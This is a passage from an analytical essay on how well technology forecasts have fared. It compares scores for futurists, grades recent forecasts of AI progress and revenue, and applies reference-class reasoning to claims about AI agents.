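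### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted a track record of people who had not become famous for being right. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, and the table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead. The last column gives the rates with every ambiguous forecast and near miss counted as wrong.

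| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Stricter rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He got 48% of his difficult predictions right, a slightly higher share than for the rest. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. Karnofsky considered the writers' record "fine" and reasoned that if people guessing casually could be right about half the time, careful forecasts about advanced AI deserve to be taken seriously.

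A few months later the software engineer Dan Luu published much lower scores for people on Wikipedia's list of futurists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. One of Kurzweil's business partners had claimed a score of 86% for the same Kurzweil predictions.

Luu objected that Karnofsky ignored near misses, which are still misses. But counting every ambiguous forecast as wrong lowers the three writers' accuracy rates by only three to nine percentage points.

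Deciding what counts as a prediction probably matters more. Arb marked as right a statement that the consequences of waste and pollution would become "more apparent and unbearable". Luu would not have scored it, because it says only that an existing trend will continue. He also left out forecasts that something "may well" happen. Vague and safe forecasts are more likely to be marked right than wrong, so removing them lowers the score. For example, a futurist with 20 successes and 30 failures has a success rate of 40%. If a strict grader removes 12 of the successes and two of the failures as too vague or too obvious, the rate falls to 22%.

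The two also disagree about how to combine grades. In 2020 volunteers graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, choosing between true, weakly true, undecided, weakly false and false. There are at least three ways to summarise the results:

- About a quarter of the grades that took a side were "true" or "weakly true", the comparison Karnofsky used.
- About 12% of all the grades were "true".
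- Only 3 of the 105 predictions, or 3%, had an average grade that rounded to "true", the measure Luu preferred.

Luu has the better argument about the 12%, because volunteers could skip predictions, so some predictions counted for more than others. But his measure is harsh. If nine volunteers grade a prediction true and three grade it false, its average rounds to only "weakly true".

The better approach depends on what the reader has to decide. A company deciding this year whether to build virtual offices needs the forecast to be right as written, including its date, and should use something like Luu's standard. A researcher deciding whether an idea deserves attention can forgive a forecast that was ten years early. Kurzweil expected telephones to translate between languages in the early 2000s, which Luu correctly marked as wrong. Phones can do it now, so the forecast would have been a poor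 basis for a product plan but not for a research programme.

The results also depend on which forecasters are scored. Luu scored nine predictions that Steve Yegge, a programmer, made about his own industry in 2004, and gave him about 50%. He also thought highly of internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s. He concluded that accurate forecasters knew their subject in depth and studied their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. However, he chose the accurate forecasters from memory and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison.

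### What the scores leave out

Muehlhauser later reviewed these studies for Open Philanthropy and found it difficult to learn much from them. The main problem is that few of the forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Kahn and Wiener, unusually, left enough clues to estimate their confidence.

Scores also depend on how easy the predictions were. Anyone can get a high score by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, and Luu says he did so mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. His record shows good judgment about which claims are extreme, but it would not have helped anyone predict which new technology was about to succeed.

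Few of the studies compare the forecasters with a simple alternative, such as random guessing. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which experts predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right, or 72%. Tossing a coin for each prediction would get nine right on average, and 13 or more right about 5% of the time. The experts probably knew something, but less than a reader might assume from the 72% alone.

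The studies also grade only what people predicted, so they miss technologies that nobody foresaw. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps their most profound limitation. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic, but notes that the success of wireless telephony surprised even some of its inventors and promoters. Forecasts that dismiss a technology can also be wrong. Luu quotes Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, saying there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant market share. These collections contain too few such forecasts to show how sceptics compare with promoters.

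Hardly any of the graded forecasts were sales pitches. Most came from officials, scholars, officers and novelists, who had less reason to exaggerate than a founder raising money or a chief executive launching a product. Marc Benioff's target of a billion agents is a different kind of forecast from a United Nations projection of city populations. Sales pitches probably do worse, though none of these studies measured how much worse. Forecasters with a stake in the result can still often be right, as NASA was with 68% of its forecasts about space.

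### Measured trends and new products

Forecasts did better when they extended a measured trend, which is the most useful pattern for judging new claims. Albright's computing forecasts and Mullins's quantitative ones both suggest this, and Kott and Perconti's results for information technology are consistent with it. *Futurism’s Track Record* adds that futurists have predicted what would be feasible far better than its long-term social consequences, and that they have often been too optimistic about timing.

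To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster needs data that show it and an understanding of what causes it. Kurzweil's forecasts show how the method can go wrong without them. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the rise was not speeding up. According to Luu, Kurzweil made a similar mistake with computer chips, assuming that progress would accelerate when engineers already expected it to become harder.

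A trend in cost or capability is also weak evidence of what people will do with the technology. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would become much cheaper, but concluded that households would install many of them. People bought mobile phones instead. Similarly, METR's measured trend in time horizons is a reasonable basis for predicting future time horizons, but a forecast of how many companies will deploy agents needs separate evidence.

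In 1967, Kahn and Wiener forecast that business use of computers would become pervasive. They were right because businesses were already buying computers for their own use, and computers kept getting cheaper. Gates had no comparable trend to extend in 2021, because hardly anyone was holding meetings in a headset. NFT trading had grown enormously, but for only about a year, and partly because buyers expected prices to keep rising.

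These results don't support discounting all technology forecasts by the same amount. A reader in 1967 who halved Kahn and Wiener's confidence, from 90% to 45%, would have been right about the list as a whole but far too pessimistic about computers and communication, where 80% of the forecasts came true. If she had then given every later claim about computing an 80% chance, she would have been far too optimistic about the metaverse and NFTs.

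## How forecasts of AI progress have scored since 2024

Most people who made checkable forecasts about AI after 2024 expected it to improve more slowly than it did. Their forecasts were least accurate on mathematics and AI companies' revenue. Forecasts that AI would have little effect on national output and employment by now were accurate.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, group by group

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd reckons that a reader would have done well to expect whatever those leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. That is one to three times as long as promised,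 about the same as for Dario Amodei's forecast if it applied only to Anthropic's code.

Todd made some of his forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy think tanks.

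| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
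| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd's forecasts for both were more optimistic than most of the panel's but still far too low. He did better on the time horizon. In October, his prediction of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track.

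He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the recent, faster rate of progress would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath shows how much the second mistake matters. The best score was 2% in early December 2024 and about 41% a year later. A straight line through those points reaches about 70% in September 2026. Suppose instead that the odds of solving a problem grow by a constant factor:

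odds = score / (100% − score)

The odds rose from about 0.02 to 0.69 in a year, and continuing at that rate gives a score of 91% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But later in December 2024, OpenAI announced a model that scored 24%, and the same method starting from that score would have predicted only 55%. The right kind of curve is therefore little help to a forecaster who can't tell which starting score is typical.

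At least one revenue forecast was too high. Todd predicted that the leading AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at an annual rate of about $107 billion in the third quarter. The superforecasters' prediction of $90 billion was closer.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They deserve only modest credit, because predicting little change is usually safe. But anyone who had foreseen the FrontierMath scores and inferred an economic boom from them would have forecast the economy less accurately than people who expected neither.

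Superforecasters had made a similar error before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a tournament on risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The AI questions were different. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the scores AI models went on to reach:

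| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Experts gave the actual results two to three and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did, but still put each one below 50%. A plausible reason for the gap is that superforecasters rely on base rates, and most of the subjects they forecast change slowly.

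### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

The largest miss was about when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one.

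In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to an important open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Researchers had expected a wait of about 29 years, but it took 21 months, a delay factor (actual wait divided by expected wait) of roughly 0.06.

Other groups' forecasts were closer, but still far off. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the community's estimate in November 2024 was October 2039 (*AI solves Millennium Problem before July 2025*). In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median had moved to December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. That question is stricter than the researchers' survey because it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, so the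 Navier–Stokes solution may not settle the question for some time.

Experts surveyed by LEAP in August and September 2025 gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

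The solution arrived almost exactly a year after the survey closed. That does not make a forecast of 60% by 2040 wrong, but it would mean about a 6% chance in the first year if the chance were the same every year. Todd had given it 7% by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the result. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

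Someone following the news in 2026 had better information than earlier forecasters but could still have missed AI's progress in mathematics. Fortune (2026) describes a growing number of AI results in the field from mid-2025, when models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in July AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by Astra, an unreleased model, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

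Even so, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that summer that the remaining Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. Astra had failed to solve them, though Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had suggested that more computing power might be enough. The article's assessment was accurate at the time but a poor guide to what AI would do within weeks.

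*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of researchers may attract people who are optimistic about AI, but that bias should have made the estimate too early, so it doesn't explain this miss. The paper also warns that answers depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 round of the same survey, researchers gave an even chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance that it could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. People who give dates 69 years apart for two such similar events probably don't have a firm view of either, so their 2054 estimate is better read as "not soon" than as a specific date.

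### A survey of what 2025 would bring

People who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most worked in or studied AI, usually with five years' experience or less, and half expected machines to be able to outperform people at every task by 2030.

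| Question | Value given with the question | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
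| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. Some forecasters had not extrapolated Cybench's trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing a high hacking score because it would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but at the time the best score was listed as 66.3%. That score was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

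The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. Going by the numbers in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two-thirds of the participants answered after OpenAI had announced the jump from 2% to 24%, so they only had to foresee the rise from 24% to 41%.

The median revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure from August 2024, but by December the companies' annualised revenue was a third higher, at about $6.4 billion. Forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to grow about 3.4-fold when it grew 4.8-fold. The outdated starting figure and the low growth estimate each account for about half the miss.

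AI revenue beat the forecasts by more than test scores did. For NFTs and the metaverse, by contrast, economic claims missed by the widest margins and were always too high. The AI revenue result also counts against the view that high test scores are no guide to products. Epoch AI is still cautious about the tests, because RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. An accurate forecast of RE-Bench scores therefore doesn't show that agents can take over a researcher's job.

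Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and came third in the survey, made the same mix of errors. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about test scores and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she predicted would be about $17 billion. Her forecast was too low for only one test, FrontierMath, and she made it about a week before the 24% score was announced.

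Cotra's median forecast for METR's longest 50% time horizon in 2026 was 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours and a one-in-five chance that it would be too long to measure properly, perhaps around 40 hours. METR's November estimate of roughly a working week is at the top of that range. She also listed five tasks and was about 80% confident, for each one, that AI would still be unable to do it by the end of the year. One was writing, from scratch, a paper that a leading mathematics journal could publish, and that autumn's results make this forecast hard to defend.

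Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, asked people for ranges on questions about AI and found that the ranges were too narrow. Forecasters can make this mistake without being too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. If a forecaster gives ten ranges and is 90% sure of each, about one result should fall outside its range. If two results fall above their ranges and two fall below, she needs wider ranges, because moving them all in one direction would improve some forecasts and worsen others.

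### Annual predictions and famous ones

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the longest continuous record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions.

Of the 20 predictions in the two most recent sets, seven were hits, seven were partial successes and six were misses, which is slightly worse than average. The 2025 set had only two hits. A partial success usually means that the prediction got the trend right but its size or the company wrong, so recent predictions have been more accurate about general trends than about details.

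They attribute many of their misses to timing. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which didn't happen by then but later came true. Their predictions about products, adoption and company behaviour scored 75% with half credit, compared with 63% for research and 38% for investment. The first two figures seem to contradict the idea that capability is easier to predict than adoption, but they cover only ten and 16 predictions, and changing one grade would move the 75% by up to ten points.

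Another tally for the same period gives a much lower score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. By September it had settled five and graded one a hit, the prediction of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's statement about agents joining the workforce, which is arguably too vague to grade.

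The ledger's combined hit rate for claims by company leaders and others is 20%, while Todd finds the leaders only slightly too optimistic. Both can be right because a prediction that comes true four months late counts as a miss in the ledger but as a small error in Todd's assessment. The ledger's claims were also chosen for their prominence, and people tend to notice a claim because it is extreme.

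### "AI 2027" and the people who wrote it

Few forecasters have made as many predictions with specific dates as the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a detailed story in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and far exceeds human ability by the end of 2027. Todd considers "AI 2027" one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at.

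Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February 2026 that events overall were moving at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which means they were taking about 1.5 times as long. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90%, which means events were taking about 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as in the scenario.

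The average combines widely different results. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the story, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure from about 65% to 75%, and using the median would have raised it to 84%.

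Some of the shortfall came from a change in the forecasters' starting estimate. They gave a low grade to AI's speed-up of software research, and one of them explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had since revised their estimate of how large the speed-up was to begin with.

"AI 2027" described agents in 2025 well. It predicted that they would struggle to find many users as personal assistants, while more specialised agents began to change programming. Its more dramatic events are set in 2027, so nobody can grade them yet.

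Kokotajlo had published an earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He reviewed it with the editor Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had predicted enthusiasm for chatbots in 2023, American restrictions on chips for China in 2024, and a shift in 2025 from larger models to letting models work for longer before answering. He also predicted that AI assistants would become common in 2026 without a jump in GDP. The chip restrictions came in 2022, two years earlier than he predicted.

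He expected AI to flood politics with propaganda and split Americans into separate online worlds, and he now thinks he was basically wrong. He overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He also thought agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. His predictions about what the technology would do have held up better than those about how society would respond.

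This is an unusually good record for a five-year forecast, though he says he got some of the exact years right by luck. People also went back to the forecast because it had turned out well. Nobody has collected the other stories people wrote about AI in 2021, so we can't tell from this essay how often the method works.

In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed, Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413, and two colleagues ranked 10th and 16th. Only staff who agreed to publish their names are included here. They did worst on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

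### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

Since early 2026 the group has repeatedly moved its forecasts earlier. One forecast is for when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027.

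The August update includes a simple version of the calculation. *U* is the number of times faster that programmers work with AI. The model assumes that *U* − 1 doubles every *D* months until *U* reaches the level of an automated coder:

months remaining = *D* × log₂((*U*<sub>goal</sub> − 1) / (*U*<sub>now</sub> − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a goal of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which put the goal 21 months away, in May 2028. The present speed-up is hard to measure. METR's second trial implied a figure between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4. Using 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and using 4 would move it to September 2027.

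Even people who share this model disagree about how likely much longer delays are. In August, Kokotajlo was 90% confident that the automated coder would arrive by April 2030 if companies went as fast as they could. His co-author Eli Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger change to their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with this technology would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

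Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they infer that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

A result this improbable under a model is a good reason to doubt the model, but it doesn't establish the new date. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Taking 80% of the acceleration on a multiplicative scale turns METR's central estimate of 2 into 2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.7, and its range into 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion with several simpler extrapolations. Most gave dates in 2027, and one gave mid-2028. All of them extend the same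 recent burst of progress, so they are not independent confirmations.

LEAP's members have expected much slower change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the vast majority of their 2025 forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel has underestimated progress on almost every test with a result so far, which is a reason to expect advanced AI earlier than its members do. Those results give little indication of how much earlier, since nobody has a track record on questions of this size.

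### Whether the scores can be trusted

The choice of questions makes it more likely that people will appear to have underestimated AI. Epoch AI says the 2025 survey was meant to track a worldview like that of "AI 2027", and about half of it concerned tests related to AI research. Researchers also tend to build tests for skills that models are starting to acquire. If the survey had given equal space to household robots, lawsuits and hospital procedures, more of the forecasts might have been too fast. A scorecard of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027, also shows that the subject of a prediction can affect its accuracy. Three of the essay's eight major predictions were on track, and only one was clearly wrong. It predicted that freely downloadable models would fade, an outcome that depended on companies' and governments' decisions as well as on the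 technology.

Todd's long list of underestimates may also amount to only a few separate mistakes, because the results are related. Scores in mathematics, programming and hacking rose together from 2024, largely because companies learned to train models to reason through problems. Suppose a forecaster gives ten ranges, each with a 10% chance that the result will be above the top. If the results were independent, all ten would land above their ranges about once in ten billion attempts, but if a single trend drove them all, it would happen one time in ten.

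The scored period is only eighteen months long and fell during a boom. At the end of 2021, after that year's surge in trading, nearly all NFT forecasts would have looked too cautious. Four years later the market was less than a quarter of its 2021 size. AI revenue could also fall, but the comparison is weaker for capability, because a model that can solve a problem keeps that ability even if investors lose interest. Open Philanthropy analysed an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI tests then too.

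Several of those who scored the forecasts had an interest in the result. Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so he benefits from a finding that he was too cautious. The AI Futures Project, which helped Epoch AI write its review, wants companies to pause or slow down. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions. All of them publish their misses, and "AI 2027" received 65% from its own authors, who could have used a higher figure. The Forecasting Research Institute had less to gain from either result, and it also found in its 2022 tournament that people had underestimated AI.

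## How much to discount a confident claim

Martin Baccardax compared the metaverse with AI in Barron's in March 2026, arguing that the same kinds of firms had made the same kinds of forecasts about both. Meta and Microsoft promoted the metaverse and now promote agents. McKinsey estimated that the metaverse could be worth up to $5 trillion by 2030, and now estimates that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of US economic value by the same year.

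### What shared promoters prove

The comparison is strongest as an argument about the promoters rather than the technologies. In 2021 the firms promoting the metaverse could hire any expert they liked. Meta has since lost about $92 billion on Reality Labs, so its executives presumably believed what they were saying. The firms' forecasts were still far off. If knowledge, money and sincerity didn't make these firms reliable about the metaverse, a listener has little reason to trust their confidence about agents.

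David Karpf, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the problem is built into the industry. In *Make Shift*, Watters (2026) quotes Karpf's forthcoming book *Vaporware, Inc.*, in which he says all technology companies have become, to some extent, "speculative finance companies". On this view, they depend on investors believing in a distant payoff. Karpf read every back issue of WIRED for the project, and in *PRE-ORDER* (2026) he writes that the futurism of the 1990s "sounds identical" to today's promises.

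Some venture capitalists were also likening agents to Web3 and the metaverse by February 2025, according to IADS's *AI agents could be the next tech hype bubble to burst* (2025). They worried that many start-ups had no clear way to grow and would have to compete with Google and Microsoft. Those are good reasons to expect start-ups to lose money, but agents sold by Google and Microsoft could still become very useful.

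Two technologies can have the same promoters without being alike. Google promoted Glass, which it stopped selling to consumers, and Android, which runs most of the world's smartphones. Nobody could have told from Google's backing alone which would succeed. In the 1990s, WIRED was similarly enthusiastic about virtual reality and the web. The earlier claims about the metaverse are therefore a reason not to rely on the same promoters' confidence in agents, but not a reason to expect agents to fail.

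Molly White, a critic of cryptocurrency, wrote for years about a field that was nearly all hype, and she found it "all too easy" to assume that AI was the same. She admits that she was quick to dismiss language models as more or less useless.

CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a think tank's briefing for policymakers, lists several ways AI differs from NFTs and the metaverse. AI can help to improve AI, one model can do many kinds of work, and people can use it on devices they already own. The last difference is the most relevant to adoption, since people had to buy a headset to get the full metaverse. The first mainly affects capability, and customers may still distrust a technology that improves very quickly.

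### Karpf's distinction between AI and its promised future

Karpf's position is more moderate than the title of his book suggests. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) argues that the promised AI future is "vaporware" (software that a company announces but never delivers), though AI itself is not. He accepts that programmers he respects find coding agents useful, and calls this "an interesting, but bounded, phenomenon".

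He also describes an email from an AI agent that offered to cut a short promotional video from his podcast for $20. He refused because he couldn't tell whether it was a scam and wouldn't give his card details to an unknown agent. The agent may well have been able to make the video, so this is a small example of how a claim about adoption can fail for reasons other than capability.

Karpf doubts the comparison with the metaverse even though he was right about the metaverse. In 2021 he wrote in Wired that virtual reality's main problem was a lack of demand. Rony Abovitz, who founded the headset company Magic Leap, bet him that the metaverse would arrive within five years. In *Oh no how what will happen to my pretend-mansion now?*, Karpf calls the belief that people will use whatever a company builds the "Field of Dreams Fallacy". He thinks AI has different problems: its finances don't add up,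 its products work less well than promoters claim, and people rely on it too much.

His view has shifted as the technology has improved. In an earlier essay, *five things i believe about actually*, he expected AI to matter about as much as the word processor and not to become a general-purpose technology (one that changes most of the economy). By November 2026 he was willing to call it one, though he dislikes the term. He told Riley (2026), in *Back to the Futurity*, that AI's effect on coding was barely visible when he finished his manuscript in January, and that mathematicians were now impressed too. He still considers the companies' stories about the future "obviously false".

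That is hard to check, because he doesn't say which stories he means or by when they should have come true. His financial argument is easier. He told Riley that Anthropic's share listing makes sense only if AI becomes 90% of the world economy and Anthropic 90% of AI. He was presumably exaggerating. Anthropic is worth roughly $2.2 trillion, which would be 20 times its yearly profit if it earned $110 billion a year. That is an enormous profit for a young company, and the shares could still be badly overpriced, but it is about a thousandth of the world's output.

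### Forecasting from a reference class

In 1979, psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a way to correct confident forecasts, which Kahneman later developed with Dan Lovallo. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned it into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. A forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, records how they turned out, and decides where the new project belongs in that range. Kahneman and Lovallo call this the "outside view", as opposed to the "inside view" that most planners take, which starts from the details of the project itself.

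Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Everyone on the team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked one member, an expert on curricula, about similar teams. He recalled that about 40% of them had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this history when he made his own estimate but had not thought to use it. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

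Construction projects also suggest how much a forecaster's incentives matter. Flyvbjerg found that new railways attracted on average 51% fewer passengers than forecast, while roads carried about 10% more traffic. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) explains that railway promoters often compete for limited national funds, which rewards exaggerated forecasts, whereas road builders usually get a fixed allocation. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" were a main stated cause of error in 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Planners also build more roads and so get more practice, which probably explains some of the gap. An AI company raising money is more like a railway promoter than a road builder.

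The outside view can also be too optimistic. In 2004 the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh expected it to cost about £320 million. A reviewer used past rail projects to estimate that £400 million would give an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line that opened in 2014, mostly along that route, cost £776 million.

### Three groups that agents could belong to

Reference-class forecasting works best for something like a railway, with dozens of earlier examples. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that choosing the class is harder for an unfamiliar technology. Seth's Blog's *In its larval state* (2026) reduces the choice for AI to whether it is like the web and email or like virtual-reality headsets. For agents there are at least three plausible groups:

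| Group | What agents share with it | Where agents differ |
|---|---|---|
| NFTs and the metaverse | Promoters, and investors' excitement | Customers pay for use and cannot resell it |
| Smartphones | Rapid improvement and quickly growing sales | A mistake can cost more than the agent saves |
| Driverless cars | Rare situations that cause expensive errors | A person can check much of an agent's work before it matters |

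The best reference class shares with AI agents the features that caused the earlier outcomes. NFT buyers hoped to resell what they bought, and metaverse companies had to persuade people to wear headsets, but neither is true of a company that pays for a coding agent every month. Driverless cars were late largely because engineers had to make them safe in unusual situations with nobody ready to take over. Letting an agent make payments is difficult mainly for the same reason, so driverless cars are probably the best guide to agents that act alone. Smartphones are a better guide to agents whose work a person or a software test can check.

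Anyone can pick a reference class that supports the conclusion they already favour. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) recommends departing from the outside view only when there is "very robust, reliable and clear evidence" that the new project's risks are different. A measured difference, such as customers increasing their spending on agents after a year, could meet that standard, but a feature that merely makes agents sound special does not.

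### What confidence and evidence are worth

Promises that are equally common among successes and failures tell a listener nothing, and promises that are slightly more common among successes tell her very little. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 20% of new technologies succeed, and promoters sound confident about 90% of the successes and 80% of the failures. The starting odds, or prior, are 1 to 4, and confidence multiplies them by 90/80 = 1.125:

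0.25 × 1.125 ≈ 0.28, which is a probability of 22%

Now suppose the listener ignores the promoter and finds evidence that is five times as likely if the technology will succeed. For example, half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures might have customers who were still paying after a year:

0.25 × 5 = 1.25, which is a probability of 56%

The same calculation shows how much the choice of reference class matters. The starting probabilities here are also invented:

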